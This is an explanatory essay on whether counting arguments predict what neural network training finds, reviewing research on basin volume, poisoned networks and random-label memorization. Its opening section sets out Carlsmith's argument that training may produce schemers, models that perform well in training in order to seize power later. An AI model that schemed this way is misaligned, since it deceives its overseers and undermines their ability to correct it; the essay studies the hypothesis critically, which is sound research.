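# Basin volume and random sampling of neural networks as tests of counting arguments

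## Many networks fit the same data: the counting argument and the basic terms

A counting argument is an inference about how probable a kind of outcome is, based on how many of the possible outcomes are of that kind. In machine learning, the argument is that if most of the solutions compatible with training are of kind X, training will probably produce an X. The best-known counting argument in AI safety is about schemers, which are AI models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for their own goals. A great many goals would give a model a reason to do this, and far fewer would make it perform well without such a plan, so a schemer can look like the more likely product of training.

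Nobody has a way to count goals, which makes the argument hard to check. Researchers can partly test it on neural networks that sort pictures or add numbers. Among networks that fit all of the same training examples, some give right answers on new examples and others fail. Researchers can build the failing networks on purpose, estimate what share of all possible networks they make up, and draw networks at random to see which kind turns up. If training keeps finding networks that succeed on new examples even though failing ones are far more numerous, counting alone is a poor guide to what training finds, at least in that setting.

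### Training, fit and generalization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Their values determine the network's output for every possible input. If a network has N weights, each setting of them is a point in an N-dimensional space called the parameter space. Even for small image classifiers, this space often has more than a million dimensions.

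Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the standard setting with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes, such as airplanes, cats or ships. The network takes in the pixel values and returns a class. Training usually starts from random weights. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers that loss. At each step, SGD takes a small batch of examples, computes which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions.

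The training error is the fraction of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Users care about the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. Researchers can't compute that probability directly because they don't know the full distribution the examples come from, so they estimate it with the test error, the fraction of mistakes on examples they held back from training. Generalization is performance on such new examples. An interpolating network fits all of its training data, with either zero training error or a loss below some stated cutoff.

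Many networks can interpolate the same data, but their predictions on new examples differ. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor one of these networks over another. Classical learning theory mostly addressed the problem instead by limiting the class of functions that the method could return. A class with little capacity (roughly, little flexibility to fit arbitrary data) cannot fit many training sets by accident, so a good fit is evidence of good generalization. Modern networks have so much capacity that the theory's guarantees become empty, yet the networks still generalize. As of August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues still regard this as an open puzzle. The usual answer is that training favors simple solutions, but they object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual network to good performance on new data.

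### Carlsmith's argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the counting argument for scheming. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period of activity over which training scores it. A model could score well because it values gold coins on the episode, as intended, because it values something that nearly always accompanies the coins, or because it values the reward itself. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as more paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Scoring well now serves any such goal, provided that scheming really is a good strategy, for instance because a high score keeps training from altering the goal. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well, so, other things equal, we should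 expect SGD to select a schemer.

Such reasoning can fail when the outcome isn't chosen at random. Factories build cars, for example, even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Carlsmith partly allows for this by granting that training will narrow the possibilities to models with high reward, and claims that schemers outnumber the rest among those models.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to finish the argument. The strict counting argument starts from the premise that more high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers, and concludes directly that SGD probably selects a schemer. He does not rely on this version because he cannot yet make sense of the inference. On its most natural reading, it treats SGD as choosing uniformly at random from the high-scoring models, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may matter to SGD. He compares this to predicting where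 a man named Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor predictor of his choice.

As a toy calculation, suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio that Carlsmith made up. If one step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals in half, a hundred steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that. The calculation shows only that an enormous ratio need not be hard to overcome. It doesn't show that SGD would use its steps this way.

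Carlsmith does endorse what he calls the hazy counting argument. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have a strong account of why training would avoid them. A model might in principle play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that one odd goal real weight just because nobody has ruled it out. He takes scheming more seriously because so many different goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, but says it is the one that moves him. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat better than human and trained with baseline methods. That estimate rests on many considerations besides the count.

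The hazy version is harder to refute because it predicts no particular frequency of schemers, but it still depends on ignorance about what SGD prefers. Carlsmith's later restatement includes this as a separate premise, that he has no strong reason to think SGD's inductive biases favor non-schemer goals. Evidence about those biases therefore bears on both versions. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize this dependence on ignorance in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objecting that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on everything else.

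### Networks can fit random labels

Networks of ordinary design can represent solutions that generalize badly, so an inability to represent them can't explain good generalization. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers twice each, once on the real data and once on a copy in which every label was replaced with a random one. In the copy, one picture of a ship might be labeled "frog" and the next "truck". Because these labels have nothing to do with the pictures, a network can only get them right by memorizing them.

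The networks memorized them. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay, two common aids to generalization. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10 percent. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and the other two consist only of fully connected layers.

| Network | Weights | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
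|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The network and the SGD settings were the same in both runs, and training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network trained there on random labels reached 95.20 percent accuracy on the training set and 0.11 percent on the test set, where guessing gives 0.1 percent. Trained on the real labels, also without the usual aids, it reached 59.80 percent on the test set. Alexnet with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was an exception and failed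 to converge on random labels. The large Inception network fitted more than 91 percent of them even with weight decay and a second such aid.

Zhang and colleagues add a theorem that explains why memorizing is so easy. For any n examples with d input values each, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labels at all. The construction is short. Choose a direction a along which every example xᵢ lands at a different place, and order the examples by that place. Choose thresholds b₁, b₂ and so on, so that exactly one threshold lies below the first example, two below the second, and so forth. Now let the network compute

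c(x) = w₁·max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

For the first example, only the first term is above zero, so w₁ can be set to give the right label. The second example involves w₁ and w₂, and since w₁ is already set, w₂ can be chosen to give the right label. The remaining weights are set the same way, one example at a time. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, which the experiment cropped to 2,352 values each, the formula gives 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

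A network that has memorized random labels is not a solution to the real task, because it gets the real labels wrong. But Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, while the test error rose with the fraction randomized, toward the 90 percent expected from guessing. Such a network interpolates the pictures that kept their true labels, yet it generalizes worse than one trained without the corrupted labels. So bad solutions exist, SGD can reach them when some labels are corrupted, and capacity alone does not rule them out. Later researchers deliberately built such solutions, called poisoned networks, which fit the real training data but give wrong answers on other examples. The label experiment does not explain why SGD avoids bad solutions when the training labels are not corrupted.

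### Counting functions and weighing them

The answer may depend partly on what one counts. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and its training data covers all but ten of the possible inputs. A function that fits the data can answer each of those ten either way, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions fit the data equally well. Only one of them is right on all ten inputs, ten are right on exactly nine, and 252 are right on exactly five.

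If every function gets the same weight, the expected score is five right answers out of ten, the same as random guessing. The chance of a perfect score is 1 in 1,024. This is a small example of the strict counting argument, and its arithmetic is correct.

SGD, however, moves through parameter space rather than choosing from a list of functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions fill far more of the space than others. Suppose, for illustration, that each wrong answer on the ten inputs divides a function's share of parameter space by r. A random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data then gets each input right with probability r/(1 + r), so the expected score is 10r/(1 + r). With r = 1 this is five again. With r = 100 it is 9.9, and the one fully correct function fills about 90 percent of the space that fits the data, even though there are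 1,023 bad functions.

The weighting need not favor the right answers. With r = 1/100, the expected score is 0.1, much worse than the count predicted. In a real network, r or whatever takes its place has to be measured. Some evidence suggests that the weighting is very uneven. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites earlier work in which the probability that random weights produce a given function varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as the function became more complex. This is simplicity bias, the tendency of random or trained networks to compute functions with short descriptions, and it helps when the right answer is simple.

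Carlsmith was aware that his count needs a weighting. In a footnote, he concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so he uses "count" loosely in place of a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets. He adds that a real computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, which would allow a literal count. But that would be a count of parameter settings, and listing many schemer-like goals doesn't show whether they take up few of those settings or many.

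### Versions of the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that networks generalize mainly because solutions that generalize well fill more of parameter space than solutions that generalize poorly. Chiang and colleagues proposed it under that name in 2022. The name has since been used for several different claims, and distinguishing them makes much of the apparent conflict in the evidence easier to follow.

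*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) states the most demanding version of the counting argument as the claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Let ρ(θ) be the probability density of a setting θ of the weights before training, and L(θ) its loss. The claim is that training ends at θ with a density proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)). Two settings with equal loss and equal starting density would then be equally likely results, and one kind of low-loss solution could be more likely than another only by filling more of the space. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. A training method that adds suitable random noise at every step does sample this way in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. SGD also distributes its end points within a single low-loss region differently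 from how the formula would.

They therefore weaken the claim so that it compares basins. A minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest or nearly the lowest loss, and its basin is the region around it where the loss stays below a cutoff. In this version, the probability that training ends in a given basin is proportional to the basin's volume, measured under the distribution of the starting weights. The claim doesn't specify where in the basin training ends. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses a still weaker version, in which gradient descent only tends to favor minima with large volumes. Even this tendency could matter a great deal in high dimensions. A minimum that is twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, and for a million weights that factor has about 300,000 digits.

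The remaining version is about total volume and does not involve SGD. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) start with a probability distribution over settings of the weights and keep only the settings that fit the training data. The volume of a set of settings is its probability under the resulting distribution. The hypothesis is that the settings that generalize well have much more volume than those that do not. This is the same as predicting good results from guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random repeatedly until a network fits the training data. Pakman and colleagues adopt a definition of this type and note that it differs from the basin-based definitions of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues. They also object that whether a solution "generalizes well" depends on the test data as well as the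 training data, so the hypothesis describes a result that simplicity bias would have to explain.

Testing one version of the counting argument does not necessarily test another. Suppose the bad solutions to some task form one basin of volume 1,000, and the good ones form a million separate basins of volume 1. A researcher who measures one basin of each kind will find the bad one a thousand times larger, but someone who draws random networks until one fits the data will get a good solution about 999 times in 1,000. Both results are correct, because the first compares single basins and the second compares total volumes. Fan and colleagues make this point about their own measurements, noting that a class of minima can be large even when each minimum is small, as long as there are many of them.

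Random draws have the opposite limitation. They measure total volume directly, but they don't show why SGD reaches the networks it does. Even if randomly drawn networks generalize as well as trained ones, SGD could reach the same test error through a bias unrelated to volume. It is more informative if the random networks do worse. If SGD reached basins in proportion to their volume, and networks within a basin generalized about equally well, then trained and randomly drawn networks should do about equally well on new data. If trained networks do clearly better, at least one of those two assumptions is false.

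## Networks trained to generalize badly, and the volume around them

Ordinary training on correct labels almost never produces a bad solution, so researchers who want to compare good and bad basins first need a "poisoned" network, one deliberately trained to generalize badly. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) built such networks and measured the volume around them.

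### The poisoned loss

Let p be the probability that a network assigns to the correct label of an example. The usual loss for that example is −log p, which is near zero when the network is confident in the correct label and grows as p falls. Huang and colleagues took a second set of examples from the same source, the poison set, and used gradient descent to minimize a sum of two terms:

L = (1 − β) × (average of −log p over the training set) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the poison set).

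The second term reverses the usual loss by penalizing the network for giving a high probability to the correct label of a poison example. An example contributes −log 0.1, or about 2.3, when that probability is 0.9, and about 0.01 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network toward right answers on the training set and wrong answers on the poison set. With enough weights, a network can bring both terms close to zero. The poison factor β is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. Ordinary training has β = 0, and raising β lowers the trained network's test accuracy.

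Two years earlier, Wu, Zhu and E had minimized almost the same sum in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017), using an "attack set" with wrong labels instead of a reversed loss. To their knowledge, nobody had reached solutions that generalized so badly before.

The clearest example in the later work uses Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of photographed digits with 531,000 extra pictures besides its training and test sets. Huang and colleagues used the extra pictures as the poison set. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, once normally and once with the poisoned loss, keeping the starting weights and all other settings the same. Both networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but the normal one scored 97.1 percent on the test set and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. The poison set did not include the test pictures, so the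 poisoned network's tendency to answer wrongly extended to pictures it was not trained on.

The effect can be more extreme on a toy problem called the swiss roll, where a network has to separate two classes of points that wind around each other in a plane. Huang (2019), a shorter article with the same title, shows two networks of the same design that both fit the training points perfectly. One scores 100 percent on new points and the other scores 7 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The second network is therefore wrong almost everywhere except at the training points.

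### Bad solutions close to the path of training

SGD may avoid bad solutions simply because they lie far from where training takes place. To test this on the swiss roll, Huang and colleagues ran SGD normally and saved the weights every ten epochs (passes through the training data). They then started the poisoned training from each set of saved weights.

The poisoned training found a bad minimum near every stage of the normal run from which it started. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was below 53 percent, hardly better than guessing. The normal run ended at 98.5 percent. The evidence for closeness is a two-dimensional map of the weights made with t-SNE, which tends to keep neighbors together but does not preserve distances, so the map is only a rough guide to how far apart the networks were. Still, the poisoned training easily reached a bad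 solution from any stage of the normal run.

The choice of training method doesn't explain much either. Huang and colleagues trained another image classifier, VGG13, on CIFAR-10 with 11 gradient methods and two that don't use gradients. All thirteen generalized far better than a linear model with 298,369 weights, which fitted the training set perfectly but scored 49 percent on the test set. Wu and colleagues compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set, which has none of the randomness of small batches. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the two differed by less than two percentage points in each of three networks. Both groups concluded that the shape of the loss over parameter space is the main reason these networks generalize. But if these runs all began from ordinary random weights, as is usual, they cannot separate the effect of the loss's shape from that of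 the starting point.

### How the volume was measured

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights leave the loss low, and sharp if they raise it quickly. Intuitively, poisoned networks should be sharp because they have to classify each training point correctly and nearby points incorrectly, so the boundary between the classes runs very close to the training points. In the swiss-roll plots, correctly classified points sit on small islands inside the other class's region, or at the ends of narrow strips. A slight change to the weights moves the boundary and leaves some of these points on the wrong side.

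To turn this into a volume, Huang and colleagues defined the basin as the points around a minimum where the loss is below 0.1. At that loss the network gives the correct training labels a probability of roughly 90 percent. They picked a random direction in parameter space, moved away from the minimum in a straight line, and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached the cutoff. With n weights, the volume is

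V = ωₙ · E[rⁿ], where ωₙ = π^(n/2) / Γ(1 + n/2).

Here ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions), and E[rⁿ] is the average of rⁿ over all directions. With two weights the formula becomes V = π · E[r²], which is the formula for the area of a circle with r² averaged because the basin isn't round.

They estimated the average from 3,000 random directions and repeated the training 10 times for the swiss roll and 4 times for SVHN. Varying β produced networks with a range of test accuracies, and those that generalized worse had smaller basins. On SVHN, the basins of good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones. The exact exponent is unreliable because a few unusually long distances can dominate an average of rⁿ.

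Wu and colleagues had found the same ordering with a different method, based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its large eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss rises steeply. They tested a small network with 3,781 weights, trained on 512 MNIST digits, and a larger one, a ResNet-32, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, the loss curved much more sharply around the solutions that generalized badly. Their measure could not rank solutions of similar quality, though, and they call it only a rough estimate of volume.

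Large basins go with wide margins around the training points, so volume favors the correct answer only if the true boundary leaves such a margin. Huang and colleagues also made a problem in which the two classes form rings and the obvious solution is a circular boundary between them. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, training produced the circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, that boundary had to pass extremely close to many points, and two networks with different random starts both learned irregular boundaries that stayed away from the more numerous class.

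### Small differences in width become enormous in volume

Good basins can have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of bad ones without being vastly wider, because the volume of a region grows with the nth power of its radius, where n is the number of weights. The table shows how much a region's volume grows when its radius increases by 1 percent in every direction. The last row uses 269,722 weights, the size of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

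| Number of weights | Volume compared with the original region |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 times |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³ times |
| 269,722 | about 10¹¹⁶⁶ times |

The last figure is 1.01 raised to the power 269,722. Its base-10 logarithm is 269,722 × log₁₀ 1.01, or about 1,165.6. If the SVHN network had about as many weights, a radius only about 9 percent larger would produce a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude. Good and bad basins can therefore look fairly similar in a two-dimensional slice and still differ this much in volume.

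Huang and colleagues conclude from the SVHN result that training is very unlikely to reach a bad minimum by chance. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it compares single basins, and there could be far more bad basins than good ones. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels for just 10,000 new pictures of digits, and nearly all of them are bad. If every bad set had a separate basin as large as the one around the poisoned network, their combined volume would roughly equal that of a single good basin 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than each of them. Real networks may have far fewer bad basins than this, or more good ones. The experiment didn't estimate the number of either kind, so their total volumes remain unknown.

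### Less poison, more datasets

Fan and colleagues extended the poisoning experiments to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added different numbers of wrongly labeled images to base training sets of 6,000 MNIST and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained networks to fit all of them. They measured the volume of each network's basin using the loss on the base set alone, with 500 random directions and the same cutoff of 0.1, and compared it with the basin volume of a network trained only on the base set.

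The poisoned basins were typically much smaller. Even wrong examples equal to about 3 percent of the original training set shrank the basin noticeably. This matters because a lightly poisoned network is closer to the mediocre solutions that training might plausibly reach than a network that gets nearly everything wrong.

Fan and colleagues present their result as poisoned minima always being smaller, but on CIFAR-10, with small amounts of poison, a few combinations of starting weights and data gave a poisoned basin that was not smaller. They attribute these exceptions to numerical error in the volume estimate and to the low test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second explanation is plausible because their fully connected network scored only 52.8 percent on the test set even when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on a tenth of them already gets many new images wrong, so a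 little poison makes less difference to how well it generalizes.

Every comparison of this kind also has a confound, because the poisoned network has to fit more examples than the normal one, and that might shrink its basin whether the labels are wrong or right. Fan and colleagues found that extra examples with correct labels also shrink basins, though less than poisoned examples do. A small basin alone therefore does not show that a solution is bad.

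### Starting from memorized random labels

The volume of low loss around a minimum measures the size of the region where training can end, but it doesn't show which starting points lead there. Those starting points form the basin of attraction, which can be much larger than the low-loss region or have a very different shape. Huang and colleagues mention this difference. They chose the low-loss region because it was easy to compute, and they list how to identify basins of attraction as an open question.

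Wu and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of basins of attraction. Because random starts almost always lead to good solutions, they argue that the basins of good minima fill almost all of the region where training starts. But for gradient descent, this nearly restates the fact it should explain. It becomes an explanation only if something measured independently, such as flatness, determines the size of these basins.

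In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) changed the starting point instead of the loss. They made several copies of each training picture, blanked out a random part of each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these copies, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original pictures with their correct labels. Nothing in this second round pushed the network toward wrong answers. The first round didn't use the correct labels, so the starting point could not have been aimed at a known bad solution.

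They tried this with four network designs on four datasets, five times each. Plain SGD still fitted the correct labels as quickly as it did from random weights, but test accuracy was up to 40 percent lower, with the largest losses on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes). Using more copies of each picture with random labels in the first round made the result of the second round worse.

The damage depended heavily on the training method used in the second round. Liu and colleagues tested three common additions to SGD. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures, ℓ₂ regularization penalizes large weights, and momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in every case.

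| Second round of training | From random weights | From memorized random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| ℓ₂ regularization | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Data augmentation and ℓ₂ | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Data augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| ℓ₂ and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Any one of the additions repairs most of the damage, and any two repair nearly all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularization not only chooses among networks that already fit the data but also changes the loss far from any solution, so that SGD can leave a bad region.

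The momentum row doesn't fit this explanation very well. Momentum leaves the loss unchanged, yet on its own it brings the results from the two starting points within 0.2 points of each other. Step size may be the reason. Liu and colleagues used the usual momentum setting of 0.9, at which steps that keep pointing the same way build up to about ten times the plain step. They say that an unusually large learning rate might free plain SGD from a bad start, and they kept to standard learning rates to avoid mixing up the two effects.

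Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues, in a reproduction also called *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, rewrote the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 in different software. They confirmed that test accuracy drops under plain SGD and recovers with all three additions, but could not match the original measurements of weight size. They also doubt that the minima are "global", since 100 percent training accuracy doesn't prove that the loss is as low as it can go. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) also reports poorly generalizing networks trained from the same kind of initialization.

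### What the starting point changes

The two plain SGD runs used the same network, images, correct labels and loss, so every basin had the same volume in both. Only the starting weights differed, yet test accuracy differed by almost 29 points. If SGD reached basins in proportion to their volume regardless of where it started, the two runs should have reached about the same test accuracy.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training, as a multiple of the size of the final weights. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved the weights about 0.95 from a random start to a good solution. Starting from weights fitted to random labels, it moved them only 0.21 before it fitted the correct labels. This suggests that it changed the starting network just enough to classify the training images correctly. With all three additions, SGD moved the weights 12.4 from the same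 start, though part of that increase may come from the measure, because ℓ₂ regularization shrinks the final weights by which the distance is divided.

However, distance alone can't explain why a random start leads to good solutions. The bad solution was about 0.88 from the original random weights, slightly closer than the good one at 0.95. This agrees with the swiss-roll map, where bad minima surrounded the whole training path.

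A defender of the volume hypothesis can reasonably reply that a normal random start would practically never produce weights that have memorized thousands of random labels. Scherlis and Belrose's version measures volume under the distribution of the starting weights, so its predictions are about normal starts, and these experiments don't contradict it. They do contradict the broader idea that any method of lowering the training loss will probably find a good solution because good solutions take up more room. Plain SGD is such a method, and it reliably fails to find a good solution when it starts from weights that have memorized random labels.

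Memorizing random labels can speed up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on different pictures, so nothing memorized in the first round was directly useful in the second. In some settings the second round went faster than from random weights, because the first layer had learned statistical patterns common to all the pictures. In others it went more slowly, because units in the later layers had become inactive. In their opening example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than from random weights, both when the second round was faster and when it was slower. They had scaled the weights back to their original size between the two rounds, so larger weights alone don't explain the lower accuracy.

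Training first on partly wrong labels can even help when the simplest solution is the wrong one. *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (2024) describes networks that used a wider range of image features after starting this way. One of its tests used photographs of birds in which the background almost always matched the kind of bird, so a network could do well using only the background. The paper tentatively suggests that fitting the wrong labels takes the network to a complicated solution, and that SGD's bias toward simple solutions is too weak to bring it back.

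Starting points of this kind also arise without corrupted labels. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) studies primacy bias, in which a network already trained on earlier data does worse on a later task than one that starts from random weights. This can happen when a developer keeps training the same network as more data arrives. The paper's remedy is to raise the learning rate again, relative to the size of the weights, for long enough that the network can replace the features it learned earlier. This improved generalization in image classification and reinforcement learning, and it fits the guess that momentum repaired bad starting points partly by making the steps larger. When training starts from weights produced by an earlier round, the volume of a basin under the original random distribution no longer equals the probability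 of ending up there.

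## How basin volume is estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

Huang and colleagues estimated a basin's volume by moving away from the minimum in random directions and averaging rⁿ, where r is the distance to the basin's edge and n is the number of weights. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that the average result over endless repetitions would equal the volume of the region it measures. Yet Scherlis and Belrose report that in practice the estimate is reliably millions of orders of magnitude too small.

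### What random straight lines miss

One reason the method can underestimate a basin's volume is that it only counts points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without the loss rising above the cutoff. Mathematicians call such a region a star domain. If the low-loss region is a long curved valley, straight lines leave it through the sides, so the estimate leaves out everything around the bend, however many directions are measured.

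Even inside the star domain, a few long directions can hold almost all of the volume. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half-width 10 along ten axes and 1 along the other 990 has the volume of 10¹⁰ unit balls (balls of radius 1), because its volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths. But a random direction typically spreads its squared length about evenly over all the axes, so only about 1 percent falls on the ten long ones together. Along such a direction, the edge is at a distance r ≈ 1.005 from the center, so a typical measurement gives a volume of r¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 145 unit balls instead of ten billion.

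The missing volume is in directions much closer to the long axes. About 99 percent of the ellipsoid's volume is in directions with at least a fifth of their squared length along those axes, and fewer than one random direction in 10⁴¹ meets that condition. Averaging 3,000 directions, the number Huang and colleagues used, would usually give an estimate of around 10,000 unit balls, still a million times too small. The estimator is unbiased only because it would, extremely rarely, sample one of these directions and return a number large enough to make up for all the low ones.

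The error grows with the number of weights, and real networks have far more of them. According to Scherlis and Belrose, if the natural logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its average is σ²/2 below the logarithm of the true volume. With σ = 3,000, the shortfall is 4.5 million, or almost two million orders of magnitude. Taking more samples barely reduces the shortfall, because nearly all of them are too low by a similar amount.

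With so many weights, the longest measured distance almost entirely determines the average. A small basin can therefore appear larger than a big one if a random direction lines up with one of the small basin's rare flat axes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only the relative sizes of basins in networks of the same design. When they used 50 directions instead of 500, every estimated volume was smaller but the trends stayed the same. This suggests that the trends aren't due to random noise, though both measurements could still miss the same long directions.

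### Infinite volumes and rescaled weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection, that the volume of a low-loss region depends on how the weights happen to represent a function. They considered networks of rectified units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying all the weights leading into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights leading out of it by α moves the network to a different point in parameter space, but the network still computes the same function because the two changes cancel.

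This is enough to make the volume infinite. Draw a small box of volume v around a minimum, small enough that the loss stays below the cutoff throughout. Rescaling moves the box elsewhere without changing the loss at any of its points. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, the moved box has volume

v · α^(n₁ − n₂).

When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the box arbitrarily large. When they are equal, the volume stays at v, but repeated rescaling by a large enough factor produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes. Gradual rescaling connects these boxes, so they belong to a single low-loss region with infinite volume. This is true for every minimum in which neither layer is entirely zero, so minima cannot be ranked by the full volume of the connected region.

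Measures of curvature have a related problem. Dividing the first layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the second layer's by 10 makes the loss's curvature 100 times larger in the first layer's directions, but doesn't change the function or its test accuracy. Wu and colleagues' Hessian measure is also open to this objection.

Unused inputs, like rescaling, can make the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels were never used in the held-out pictures of a handwritten-digit dataset. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the result on those pictures, so the measured region is unbounded in those directions.

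It is less clear how much this weakens the earlier comparisons. Dinh and colleagues prove that sharp copies of good networks exist, but ordinary training starts from weights of standard sizes and may rarely reach the extreme copies. Measuring only the star domain also reduces the problem somewhat. Fan and colleagues calculated the star domain's exact area for a toy network with two weights and found that rescaling the weights did not change it, even though the full low-loss region was infinite. They leave open whether this holds in higher dimensions.

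The box formula shows that rescaling generally changes the volume. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so it maps the star domain around the original setting onto the star domain around the rescaled one and multiplies the volume by the same factor, α^(n₁ − n₂). The toy network's volume stayed the same because each of its layers had one weight. In a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, the first layer has 200,704 connection weights and the second has 32,768. Doubling the first set and halving the second would multiply the star domain's volume by about 10⁵⁰⁵⁵⁴ without changing any output.

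To guard against this, Fan and colleagues made each random step proportional to the size of the weights in the same layer or filter. This measures distance relative to the existing weights, which removes the effect of rescaling. They also repeated the MNIST measurements without this correction. The results varied more, but the trends were the same, so differences in weight size probably don't explain their main findings on MNIST.

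### Measuring behavior instead of loss

Scherlis and Belrose changed both the region and the way of searching it. They define the region by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original network assigns probabilities pᵢ to the possible answers to an input, and the altered network assigns them qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all the answers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If there are two possible answers and the first one's probability drops from 90 to 85 percent, the divergence is about 0.011 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

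Their usual cutoff was an average of 0.01 nats over held-out inputs. The original network always has the lowest possible value, so the method also works on a half-trained network that is far from a minimum of the loss. But the region contains only networks that behave almost exactly like the original, so it is not a basin of low training loss. A broad basin could hold many such regions, with different predictions on new examples.

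They also replaced ordinary volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution used to draw a network's starting weights. This local volume can never exceed 1, even if the region extends to infinity. It is also easier to interpret, because it is the chance that randomly drawn starting weights fall in the region. Its negative base-2 logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out the region from the starting distribution, so a smaller local volume means a more complex network.

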